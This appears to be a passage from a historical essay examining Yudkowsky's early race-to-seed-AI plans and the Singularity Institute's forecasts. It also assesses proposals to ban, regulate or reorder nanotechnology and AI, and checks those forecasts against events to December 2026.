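| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He did not give values for the outcomes. Suppose the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth minus x, and anything else is worth 0. Then:

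value of action 1 = 0.5 − 0.3x

value of action 2 = 0.45 − 0.2x

Action 2 is better when x is greater than 0.5, meaning that nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. Compared with action 1, it lowers the chance of a Singularity by five percentage points and the chance of nanowar by ten. If the two outcomes are equally important, x is 1, so action 2 scores 0.25 and action 1 scores 0.2.

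If x is very large, the chance of nanowar determines which technology should come first. Yudkowsky's first rule of navigation, don't lose permanently, has the same effect. A satirical post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, takes such reasoning to an extreme. It supposes that the future could hold 10⁵² lives and that rushing to build AI has one chance in 10⁴⁰ of saving them, which is worth a trillion lives on average. By its reasoning, if saving a life costs $3,000, humanity should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion. The multiplication is correct, but nobody can tell a probability of one in 10⁴⁰ from one in 10⁶⁰, and at the lower probability the same project would be almost worthless.

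Yudkowsky had a rule against this kind of mistake. He said he never did the arithmetic and only tried to get quantities right to within a factor of ten. If slightly different assumptions changed the advice, he thought navigation was the wrong method. By that standard, his own example is too close to call unless x is large.

The third column causes a deeper problem. In an early essay, Yudkowsky argued that civilisation would keep changing until it either created superintelligence or wiped itself out. The AI researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes this passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). If Yudkowsky was right, "anything else" is only a temporary outcome. Suppose a fraction q of those worlds eventually reach the Singularity and the rest destroy themselves. The total chance of a Singularity is then:

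action 1: 0.5 + 0.2q

action 2: 0.45 + 0.35q

Every world now ends in one of two ways, so Action 2 is better whenever q is greater than one-third, however bad nanowar is. This assumes that a late Singularity is worth as much as an early one. Yudkowsky agreed, writing in 1999 that from an altruistic perspective he did not care whether it came now or in ten thousand years. The choice therefore depends on what people would do with the extra time.

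### Plans for losing the race

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology might already have too much of a head start. He wrote that he would be "overjoyed" to have until 2020 to create a seed AI, but that the real deadline might be closer to 2005. He therefore proposed several ways for humanity to survive if nanotechnology came first.

One proposal was to put survival stations in space. Each would have to support life indefinitely, hold enough people to grow into a new society, and stay out of the line of fire. He reasoned that if any intelligent beings survived in the Solar System, one of them would eventually program an AI. The stations would have to be ready before military nanotechnology, but people would probably need nanotechnology to build them. He therefore suggested design-ahead, which meant designing the stations before the technology to build them existed. He thought that even paying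 for one paper on what such a station would need would be an improvement.

He thought the most effective strategy of all was a second use of design-ahead, in which programmers would design a seed AI for molecular computers before those computers existed. At first, the AI could make up for low intelligence by searching through vastly more possibilities. His model was Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two. (Deep Blue's actual figure was about 200 million.) If brute force could take a program as far as human intelligence, the Singularity would follow nanotechnology about as soon as the molecular computers were ready.

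This partly solved the problem he had raised in January 1999, when he thought debugging such a program would take too long. But nobody could test the program properly on the computers of 2000, so some of the debugging would still have to wait.

If the program failed, doctors might attach tiny devices to the neurons of a living brain to try to produce someone who could finish the job. Yudkowsky noted that machines that can work safely inside a body are much more advanced than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. Anyone trying the brain procedure would have to plan far ahead, trust whoever controlled the technology, or ignore safety. He also wanted the future staff of his institute to make friends with Zyvex so they would be present when the breakthrough came.

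The last plan was for the aftermath of a nuclear war, which he thought could set civilisation back ten to fifty years. The race between AI and nanotechnology would then begin again. To improve the odds, he suggested storing knowledge of AI and computer hardware somewhere likely to survive, such as Australia, and perhaps burying a time capsule that could last a thousand years.

### How likely was AI to win?

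The case for hurrying depends on when AI and nanotechnology would arrive, and Yudkowsky gave date ranges only for nanotechnology. Those ranges allow an estimate of the chance that an AI finished in a given year would come first. The estimate assumes that the probability outside each range is split equally between earlier and later years, and that the chance that nanotechnology has already arrived rises evenly between the dates he gave.

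| AI finished in | Chance that nanotechnology has not yet arrived |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 88% |
| 2010 | 63% |
| 2015 | 18% |
| 2020 | 2 or 3% |

These figures use his original midpoint of 2012. After he moved it to 2010, even a project that met its target date had only about a 50% chance. The table also shows why he wanted to hurry, since each year of delay between 2005 and 2015 lowers a project's chance by about seven percentage points.

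But the whole table depends on his belief that nanotechnology was almost certain to arrive by 2020. If there were instead a 40% chance that it would take much longer or prove impossible, and his curve were otherwise right, an AI finished in 2020 at the ordinary pace would have about a 42% chance of coming first, instead of 2 or 3%. Acceleration would still help, but it would no longer be almost the only hope, and a plan that made AI safer by taking longer would look much better.

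Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. He was setting a date that would be early enough if they didn't. This is reasonable if the only downside of being early is some wasted effort, but the downside is much greater if an AI built in a hurry is also more dangerous.

### Was any Singularity a win?

In March 1999, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. His most realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI and before 2015 for nanowar, and his most extreme dates were 2006 and 2003 respectively. He expected the first superhuman mind that started out as a person no earlier than 2025, and more realistically in 2040. He concluded that it was too risky for people to be choosy about what kind of Singularity they accepted.

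Den Otter, who quoted these figures on the Extropians' list, strongly disagreed. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated the danger of "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and underestimated the danger from superhuman minds, which the Extropians called Powers. He believed that any Power other than himself would have him at its mercy. He preferred to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become a Power, and to wait in space, perhaps on Mars, while other people fought.

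Yudkowsky replied that this was a hopeless strategy even for someone who cared only about himself. If only one person could become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and no one's chance could be more than one in a hundred. He also argued that AI would be possible much earlier and that delay made a war more likely. He concluded that den Otter would do better to help build an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

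In January 2000 den Otter said that without evidence people should assume a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!" He argued that a change that stopped a Power from caring about other people might also stop it from caring about itself. Even the winner of den Otter's competition might therefore not survive in any form worth having.

Another list member, Xiaoguang Li, suspected that a Power would care about people no more than people care about viruses, and put the probability of this above 99%. He therefore questioned whether creating one would improve humanity's chances at all. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, but that the chance of surviving was certainly no lower than 10% and no higher than 60%.

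Vinge's idea of the Singularity made this range easier to accept. If nobody could predict what a superhuman mind would do, an AI built hastily, an AI built carefully and an uploaded person all seemed equally unpredictable, and there was no obvious reason to wait for one rather than another. But being unable to predict a machine's behavior doesn't show that careful design makes no difference. Programmers can't predict every move their chess program will make, but how they build it affects whether it plays to win.

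Yudkowsky had a further reason not to wait. In the same reply to Li he wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, and not because people had made a heroic effort. On this view, the chance that an AI will be benevolent is fixed, and hurrying doesn't reduce it. Suppose also that humanity dies if nanotechnology comes first. Then:

chance of survival = chance that AI comes first × chance that AI is benevolent

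If the second number is fixed, the only option is to raise the first. But if careful design can improve the second number, the opposite conclusion may hold. By Yudkowsky's curve, finishing in 2010 instead of 2005 lowers the first number from 88% to 63%. If an AI built by 2005 has a 30% chance of being benevolent, five more years of work are worth it if they raise that chance above about 42%.

Li had described one alternative, actively suppressing technology, but considered its harms well known. Yudkowsky thought suppression could not work for long because nanotechnology and AI would keep getting easier to develop until one person could build either. He thought people could steer towards one or the other, but "we can't slow down". If he was right, humanity will have to face the danger from AI at some point, and facing it early avoids the danger from nanotechnology.

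Bostrom made a more careful version of this argument in 2002. The satirical post quotes his view that superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology, and so shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer that superintelligence come first, and it doesn't depend on predicting a date for either technology. But it doesn't show that a hurried superintelligence is better than a later, safer one.

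### The Singularity Institute and its dates

*The Plan to Singularity* called for a nonprofit organisation to fund and manage the work. Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to found it, because he lacked the personality for it and wanted to write the AI. But in July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list. They incorporated it in Atlanta.

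Yudkowsky soon noted on the plan that much of it was obsolete. He now thought seed AI might need far fewer resources, so a private team could build it in three stages without an open-source project or an AI industry. He kept the old strategy as a fallback. The Institute was still developing a version of the Flare language in 2001.

The Institute's best guess, published on its website, was that its final AI would become superhuman between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that he had taken his real guess, "around 2008 to 2015", and widened it by "moving the dates outward until it didn't seem very likely" that the Singularity would come before or after them. He moved the early date by three years and the late one by five. People who adjust a first guess this way usually stop too soon, and his first guess already assumed that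 the project would work. The dates the Institute considered most likely, 2008 and 2010, were also in the early half of his real guess.

| Year stated | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Singularity | about 2025 |
| January 1999 | Singularity or extinction | 2025, between 2005 and 2040 |
| March 1999 | seed AI | 2020, or 2006 at best |
| January 2000 | target for seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 |
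| 2000 | the Institute's superhuman AI | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |
| January 2001 | Singularity | about 2008, possibly as late as 2020 |

Jim Fehlinger, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays, noticed in January 2001 that the predicted date kept getting earlier. He remembered it as first 2035, then 2025 and now 2008, which would come before he had paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky told him not to rely on escaping the mortgage but called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He gave four reasons for the change.

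His main reason was that he believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself, on a cluster of ordinary computers. Earlier he had imagined the whole human race pooling its computers and programming skill to do it. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, because he thought the brain used most of its power to compensate for slow neurons. With computers doubling in power every eighteen months, that change alone would move the date from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010.

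Nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, cognitive science and commercial AI had also advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had stopped asking how silly it was to expect a state pension before the Singularity, and now asked when he would have to do something if he wanted to do it first. The new question requires an earlier date even if nothing else has changed, because someone who wants to be on time has to allow for the Singularity coming early.

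Yudkowsky did not always present these dates as forecasts. In another statement he said he had a "target date" rather than a projected one. He would have liked the Singularity to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance with a hundred million dollars a year, a thousand times the sum he had proposed to start with. Fehlinger could still fairly treat 2008 as a forecast, since Yudkowsky defended it as one.

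### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI gradually. The Institute's website already based its claim that superhuman minds would be friendly on the particular AI it planned to build. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) made AI friendliness a field of study. The paper set out to describe a design for a benevolent AI and to work out which differences between human and machine psychology designers could control. In 1999 Yudkowsky had believed that no heroic effort would decide whether a Power was benevolent, but he was now attempting one.

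The change was still incomplete. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 proposals for AI and saw what was wrong with them. The Institute's public image changed more slowly. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* lists Friendly AI among the Singularity Institute's research subjects, alongside seed AI and the Singularity. In April 2004, according to the description copied in Nova's *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, the Institute was still "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". By the time Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) published *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

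Yudkowsky's website explains the new position with an analogy. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. A mind able to rewrite itself should likewise tend to keep its existing goals, so the goals of the first such mind may decide the future of life from Earth. The old ranking treated AI as the way to win and a bad AI as a risk worth taking. But if the first AI's goals are permanent, a bad AI is a permanent loss, as nanowar was in the plan of 2000.

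Yudkowsky was harsh about his earlier reasoning. In *Raised in Technophilia*, another essay from 2008, he traces his fear of nanotechnology to an argument in 1997 or 1998 about whether defence would be easy. Other enthusiasts talked about unbreakable walls of diamond, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. He first noticed then that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. In response, he decided to build AI as fast as possible, as he had already planned, "but now, with a different reason".

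Yudkowsky had already chosen AI over nanotechnology in a 1996 email, before he argued for it using CRNS time and navigation, which look like a neutral method for choosing among technologies. This weakens the plan as evidence that AI should come first. An argument found after its conclusion can still be sound, but its author has less reason to look for mistakes. The plan, for example, gives no figures for how easily each technology could be accelerated.

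His original reason for building AI, as he reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, was an argument about the meaning of life. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect which action has the highest expected value. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Since they have failed to discover it for thousands of years, they should build a superintelligence to do so. If the superintelligence wiped out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong.

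In September 1998 he had put this more personally in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. He wrote that he was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race, and that the relative probabilities "really" didn't matter.

The 1997 argument is right that if all outcomes are equally valuable in some possible world, that world can't affect the choice between them. But this doesn't show what a superintelligence would do in a world where life does have meaning. Yudkowsky had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be compelled to do what is right, and he later recognised this as his mistake. A machine might understand what people value without wanting to protect it.

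When he was younger, Yudkowsky did not want to slow down, because nanoweapons might come before superintelligence and because so many lives were at stake. He later rejected this reasoning, arguing that a superintelligence built on a vague understanding would fail however good the reasons for hurrying. This would rule out the brute-force seed AI of 2000, which was supposed to succeed through computing power because its designers did not understand enough to make it clever.

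Yudkowsky eventually disowned his early writings. He wrote that readers should treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he did not share. His website calls everything dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". Both cutoffs cover *The Plan to Singularity*, every message quoted here from the Extropians' list, and *Creating Friendly AI*.

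Garfinkel thinks the disavowal is incomplete. As he remembers it, Yudkowsky's essays about his early mistakes are mostly about how slowly he came to see the danger of AI, and Yudkowsky doesn't examine in them why he was so confident in his dates for nanotechnology and AI. In the early essay that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel thinks this early confidence resembles Yudkowsky's later near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, and advises readers not to give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight.

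Garfinkel admitted from the start that he had picked out bad predictions. After the discussion, he added that he should have explained how he chose them and done more to defend his advice. One critic replied that people who enter a new field early will have mixed records, and that Yudkowsky's general direction deserved more trust than his exact probabilities. Garfinkel still thought the nanotechnology forecast was different from an ordinary youthful mistake, because Yudkowsky had based years of his work on it, including helping to found an organisation.

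## Proposals to slow, regulate or reorder the technologies

Yudkowsky's answer to the danger of nanotechnology was to build an AI first. Others who accepted similar forecasts wanted to give up the most dangerous research, write safety rules for it, put it under international control or build defences against what it produced. In 1993, Vinge had already given a reason to doubt that most of these plans would work.

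### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world is "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation gives its owners an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances only ensures that somebody else gets them first. He also argued that if the safety rules built into a superhuman machine were strict enough to make it safe, they would also make it less capable, and people competing with each other would choose the more capable version.

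He thought people still had some choice, because they start the process and can influence the conditions in which it begins. He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that it may not be clear which push is right.

His argument is mostly about whether the Singularity will happen, not when. If most rich countries obeyed a ban, the remaining countries would have fewer researchers and less money, and might take decades longer to do the work. The argument is strongest when the dangerous version of a technology is the more useful one. If the safe version is cheaper or works better, competition favours it. Drexler and Phoenix thought their nanofactory had this advantage over free-living replicators, but safer versions of weapons are much less likely to have it.

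### Joy: giving up the research

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research on technologies judged too dangerous. He concluded that people had to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" after rejecting the alternatives. He thought that escaping into space would leave most people behind, and that the survivors might take their problems with them. He also thought that defensive shields would be as dangerous as the weapons and would not be ready in time. Joy did not list the research he would stop, and thought people would first have to agree on what they wanted from the future.

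His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons take enormous effort to develop, but other states and terrorists can then copy them easily, so a country that develops them makes itself less safe. International conventions banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

Joy wanted a similar system for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with verification "on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new legal protection for their trade secrets before they let inspectors in. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules, even if they suffered badly for it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

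The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested. The 1972 convention bans weapons but still lets biologists study the same germs to make vaccines, whereas Joy wanted to restrict the knowledge itself. The convention also has no inspection system, so it cannot serve as a model for verification. Jacobstein (2006) points out in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that massive violations began almost immediately.

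Joy himself said that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder verification becomes, and he accepted that his three technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses. Thomas Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, added that few organisations want biological weapons but almost everyone would want nanotechnology. He also argued in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006) that countries that obeyed a ban would have no defence against one that didn't, unless they secretly broke it too.

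The case for relinquishment depends on Joy's forecast that small groups would soon be able to cause mass destruction. If that ability was a century away, a ban in 2000 would have deprived people of new medicines for decades before it prevented any attack. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined Joy's call for a moratorium.

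### Kurzweil: giving up less

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted a narrow form of relinquishment, which would give up machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment but continue the rest of nanotechnology. He argued that a broad ban would require a totalitarian world government and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He wanted governments to spend much more on defences, especially against engineered viruses.

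Kurzweil's main evidence that defences could keep up was the record of computer viruses. People keep writing viruses, others keep finding ways to stop them, and nobody proposes to shut down the internet. But defenders against computer viruses can lose sometimes and learn from the damage, while defenders against a physical replicator might not get a second chance. Kurzweil recognised that the stakes would be higher, and expected people to work harder on defence because of it.

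His case against a broad ban also depends on his expectation that nanotechnology would result from a general trend towards smaller devices. He thought this trend consisted of many harmless steps in many industries, so nobody could stop it without stopping technology as a whole. That is a good argument about computer chips, but if an assembler needs a large, coordinated programme, as Drexler had come to believe by 2003, governments would have a much clearer target. They could refuse to fund the programme, and might notice if a rival started one.

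### Foresight's rules for designers

Kurzweil took his narrow rule from the Foresight Institute, whose guidelines originated at a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The twelve participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, the AI specialist Neil Jacobstein and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. They were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared in April 2000. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version on 14 June.

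The central rule was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The Foresight Institute suggested several ways for designers to achieve this:

- A device could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped.
- It could need instructions broadcast from outside in order to copy itself, so that its operators could stop it by turning off the transmitter.
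- It could have a built-in date on which it stops working.
- It could store its blueprint in encrypted form.

Encryption was meant to prevent evolution. In a living cell, a copying error may change one small feature and leave the rest working, and natural selection can preserve the change if it helps. If the blueprint is suitably encrypted, a single error turns the decoded instructions into nonsense, so the faulty copy does not work and cannot reproduce.

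These rules guard well against accidents if designers follow them, but they do little to stop an attacker, who can leave the safeguards out. Jacobstein later acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

The guidelines had no legal force. They were modeled on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which many privately funded laboratories followed voluntarily. But the NIH funded much of the research in its field and could attach conditions to its grants, while Foresight had no comparable budget. Genetic engineers in the 1970s also had experiments to submit for review, whereas nobody in 2000 had a molecular replicator to which the guidelines could apply.

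Joy joined a discussion of the draft in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance. The published version mentioned discounts on premiums for developers who followed the rules. Such discounts could encourage developers to prevent small accidents, but no insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere. Joy had cited a similar argument in a footnote to his article, that if developers were liable for all the harm they caused, none could cover that risk, so in theory none should begin.

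Version 4, published in October 2004, turned the guidelines into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule, though the Foresight Institute said precise scoring was unnecessary. By then it had also adopted Drexler and Phoenix's view of self-copying machines, so the rules told developers to avoid them except in approved and controlled circumstances. If that view was right, a manufacturer would lose very little by obeying the main rule, and Vinge's argument about competition would hardly apply. Jacobstein recalled that organisations still found the guidelines hard to accept because they explicitly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation.

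The participants did not endorse any treaty. They argued that a 100% effective ban might avoid the risks, but that a 99.99% effective ban would leave nanotechnology to the 0.01% who ignored it. This assumes that the 0.01% could finish the work without published research, specialist suppliers or many colleagues. If they couldn't, an imperfect ban might still delay the technology for a long time. Their objection to a ban also applies to voluntary guidelines, since people who would evade a ban would be unlikely to follow a scorecard.

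### Shields that must come first

Drexler proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines to guard against people who ignore the rules. The plan depended on the democracies developing assemblers first and having time to build the shield, as he hoped they would.

Joy compared a shield against replicators to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that local defences might let through only a few per cent of missiles but that a shield over the whole country was "nonsense". Leaks are even more serious with replicators. A defence that stops 97% of missiles saves most of its targets, but if a single strike destroys 97% of a population of replicators, the survivors can replace the losses in about five doublings. At Drexler's rate of one doubling every 1,000 seconds, that takes less than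 an hour and a half. A shield therefore has to keep destroying replicators faster than they multiply.

Like Freitas's defences, a shield also has to be in place before an attack. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence, so there would probably be a period of vulnerability between the two. The length of this period matters more than when it begins. If there is a 5% chance each year that somebody releases such a weapon, the chance of avoiding an attack without a shield is about 60% over ten years, but about 90% over two. Speeding up nanotechnology as a whole helps only if it shortens the period of vulnerability.

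A shield that could copy itself in the wild would break Foresight's central rule, but Kurzweil was willing to make an exception for it. Jacobstein preferred defensive machines that could not copy themselves without outside help, with several layers of security in case an attacker tried to turn them against the people they protected. He expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other, like predators and prey. If he was right, the first working shield would not end the period of vulnerability, because defenders would have to stay ahead indefinitely.

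### One nanofactory for everyone

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wanted an international administration to control molecular manufacturing. Its plan, as Vandermolen describes it, began with a secret crash programme to build a nanofactory before any rival could. The administrators would then distribute copies around the world, starting with the poorest regions. These would be the only approved nanofactories, and they would have built-in limits on what they could make. Governments could have the benefits of nanotechnology without developing it themselves, but would risk losing those benefits if they started their own programmes.

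This plan addresses Vinge's objection more directly than a ban does, because it tries to remove the economic reason for cheating. But the military reason remains, since a government that wants advanced weapons still has a reason to build its own factories if the approved ones do not make them.

Vandermolen thought an international organisation should run the programme. Research was spread over so many countries that the United States might fall behind if it worked alone, and other countries would resent an American monopoly if it succeeded. But he accepted that secrecy would be "horrendously difficult" with so many countries involved, and that the necessary agreements would take many years. The Center forecast that molecular manufacturing was likely by 2015, which left little time to reach them. Vandermolen was less sure about the date and thought the technology might be ten years away or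 fifty.

Hackers everywhere would also try to break into the factories. Vandermolen suggested that the factories should destroy themselves if tampered with, since replacements would be cheap. But one successful break-in could be enough, because an unlocked factory could make more unlocked factories. He considered requiring a controlled additive in the raw material, much like Foresight's "vitamins", but saw that this would make the additive as valuable as oil and defeat the goal of cheap manufacturing for all.

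### A treaty for "inner space"

In 2002 Sean Howard, a writer on arms control, proposed a treaty for what he called "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* contains his two drafts, which have very different terms.

The first draft rewrites the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, often changing only a few words. It would allow peaceful nanotechnology but forbid any weapon based on it. Governments would be responsible for the work of private companies on their territory, pay for damage it caused in other countries, and open all nanotechnology facilities to one another's inspectors. The second draft would prohibit all engineering of atoms and molecules and preserve the atomic and molecular world as a kind of wilderness. It borrows a phrase that the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, "necessarily an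 evil thing considered in any light".

Howard thought governments would prefer the first draft, because they and industry were already investing heavily. But he did not know how inspectors could tell defensive research from offensive research, or how companies could keep their secrets. The Outer Space Treaty was a poor guide to both problems, because its inspection rule covers bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies, which nobody had built, whereas nanotechnology already involved laboratories all over the world. The second draft has a definition problem, because chemists also rearrange atoms and molecules. Jacobstein noted that if size is the only test, most of chemistry counts as nanotechnology.

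The treaty depended less on a date than the other proposals did. Howard thought the danger was "neither present nor clear", and worried as much about improved biological weapons as about grey goo. His difficulty was that nobody could write precise controls until the technology took shape, and by then it might be too late to introduce them. He saw no realistic prospect of early negotiations. The natural place for them was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had listed new weapons of mass destruction as a possible topic since 1978 but had never taken the item up. In 2002 it was deadlocked on everything else.

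### Bostrom: changing the order

Bostrom (2001) presented an early version of *Existential Risks* at a Foresight gathering, then sent it to the Extropians' list that May. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total risk below 25%.

Bostrom also ranked the ways in which a sudden disaster might cause extinction, roughly from most to least likely. The first six were:

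1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the end of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. a badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. an accident with nanotechnology, or grey goo

He offered this order as a basis for discussion and did not give a probability for each item.

Like Vinge, Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited harm, but a single violation involving replicators could be fatal. He therefore proposed differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors,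 and delay the development and spread of biological weapons.

Reordering technologies is easier to reconcile with Vinge's argument than banning them, because it doesn't require anyone to stop a technology forever. But it does require knowing in advance which research is protective. Bostrom's paper describes how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. A policy that sorted projects by their purpose would probably have allowed this project, because it was meant for pest control.

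Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, mainly because that order would shorten the period of vulnerability, perhaps from ten years to two in the earlier example. A superintelligence could also advise people on policy. But he thought nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded person rather than an AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

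This preference partly depends on Bostrom's ranking of the risks, which put the misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Someone who reversed those two would have more reason to delay superintelligence, even if that meant a longer period without a shield. Bostrom, like Yudkowsky, thought people would have to face the danger from superintelligence eventually, but a later superintelligence might still be safer.

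Bostrom was prepared to go further than Joy if nanotechnology did come first. He imagined a situation in which one laboratory had built an assembler, others would soon follow, and designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet. He thought responsible countries should then agree on strict temporary limits, press the rest to join, and use force if persuasion failed, even against a country that had not attacked anyone. The threat of force might persuade some governments to cooperate, but it would also give others a reason to hide their programmes or strike first, the kind of crisis Gubrud feared.

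### What governments did

*Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) compared three policies: prohibiting nanotechnology, restricting it to the military, and combining modest regulation with strong civilian research. US policy came closest to the third, but with far more research than regulation. President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's article, with initial funding of $497 million. For 2002 the Bush administration asked for about $519 million, and Congress raised this to $604 million. The next request was $679 million.

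The Department of Defense received $180 million of the 2002 money, second only to the National Science Foundation. The Environmental Protection Agency received $5 million, less than 1% of the total. Howard found no money set aside for new weapons, but in March 2002 the Army gave MIT a $50 million contract to develop materials for soldiers' uniforms and armour. Other countries' governments also increased their combined nanotechnology budgets, from $316 million in 1997 to $835 million in 2001.

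Most of this money went to new materials, electronics and medicine, so it was not evidence that governments had rejected Joy's argument about replicators. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle still expected governments everywhere to regulate artificial replicators very tightly once they existed.

In December 2003 President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised nearly $3.7 billion for research. The Act also ordered a study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The subjects to consider included self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and defensive technologies. The Act did not make any of Foresight's rules binding.

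## How the forecasts compare with events to December 2026

Nobody had built an assembler by December 2026, although nearly all the forecast dates for one had passed, so there were no self-copying machines to which the proposed rules could apply. Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence runs to 2030 and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029, so neither deadline has passed. AI already does some of what they described.

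| What would arrive | Forecast | December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine | before 2001 (Good) | none by 2001 | failed |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 (Vinge) | superhuman at some tasks, below professional standard at others | open |
| AI that can do everything a human can | 2029 (Kurzweil) | as above | open |
| The Singularity Institute's own superhuman AI | 2005 to 2020 | never built | failed |
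| Supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2015 to 2024, on the high estimate (Bostrom) | first in 2018 | succeeded |
| $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain | 2020s (Moravec), about 2020 (Kurzweil) | close to Moravec's figure, short of Kurzweil's | Moravec roughly right, Kurzweil wrong |
| Molecular assembler | 2000 to 2025 (*Wired* panel), 2002 to 2020 (Yudkowsky), almost certainly by 2020 (Treder) | none | failed |
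| General-purpose assemblers | "early decades" of this century (Drexler) | none | open, but vague |
| Most technology at the nanometre scale | 2020s (Kurzweil) | true of chips, not of most products | partly right |
| Uploading | 2040 at the pace of 2000 (Yudkowsky) | wiring map of a fly's brain | open |
| Surgery or drugs that make adults cleverer | 2010 to 2015 (Bradbury, Yudkowsky) | none | failed |
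| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 (Yudkowsky) | crude sensors only | failed |
| Nanobots in the brain | 2030s (Kurzweil) | none | open |
| War with nanotechnology weapons | before 2015 (Yudkowsky) | no such weapons | failed |

### Machine intelligence

Good's forecast was the first to fail, when the twentieth century ended. Yudkowsky's early dates have also failed, including "approximately 2025", which he gave for the Singularity in his 1996 email.

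The AI of late 2026 is nevertheless very capable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour. Most of the tasks involve software. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the organisation's original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones to keep up with the models.

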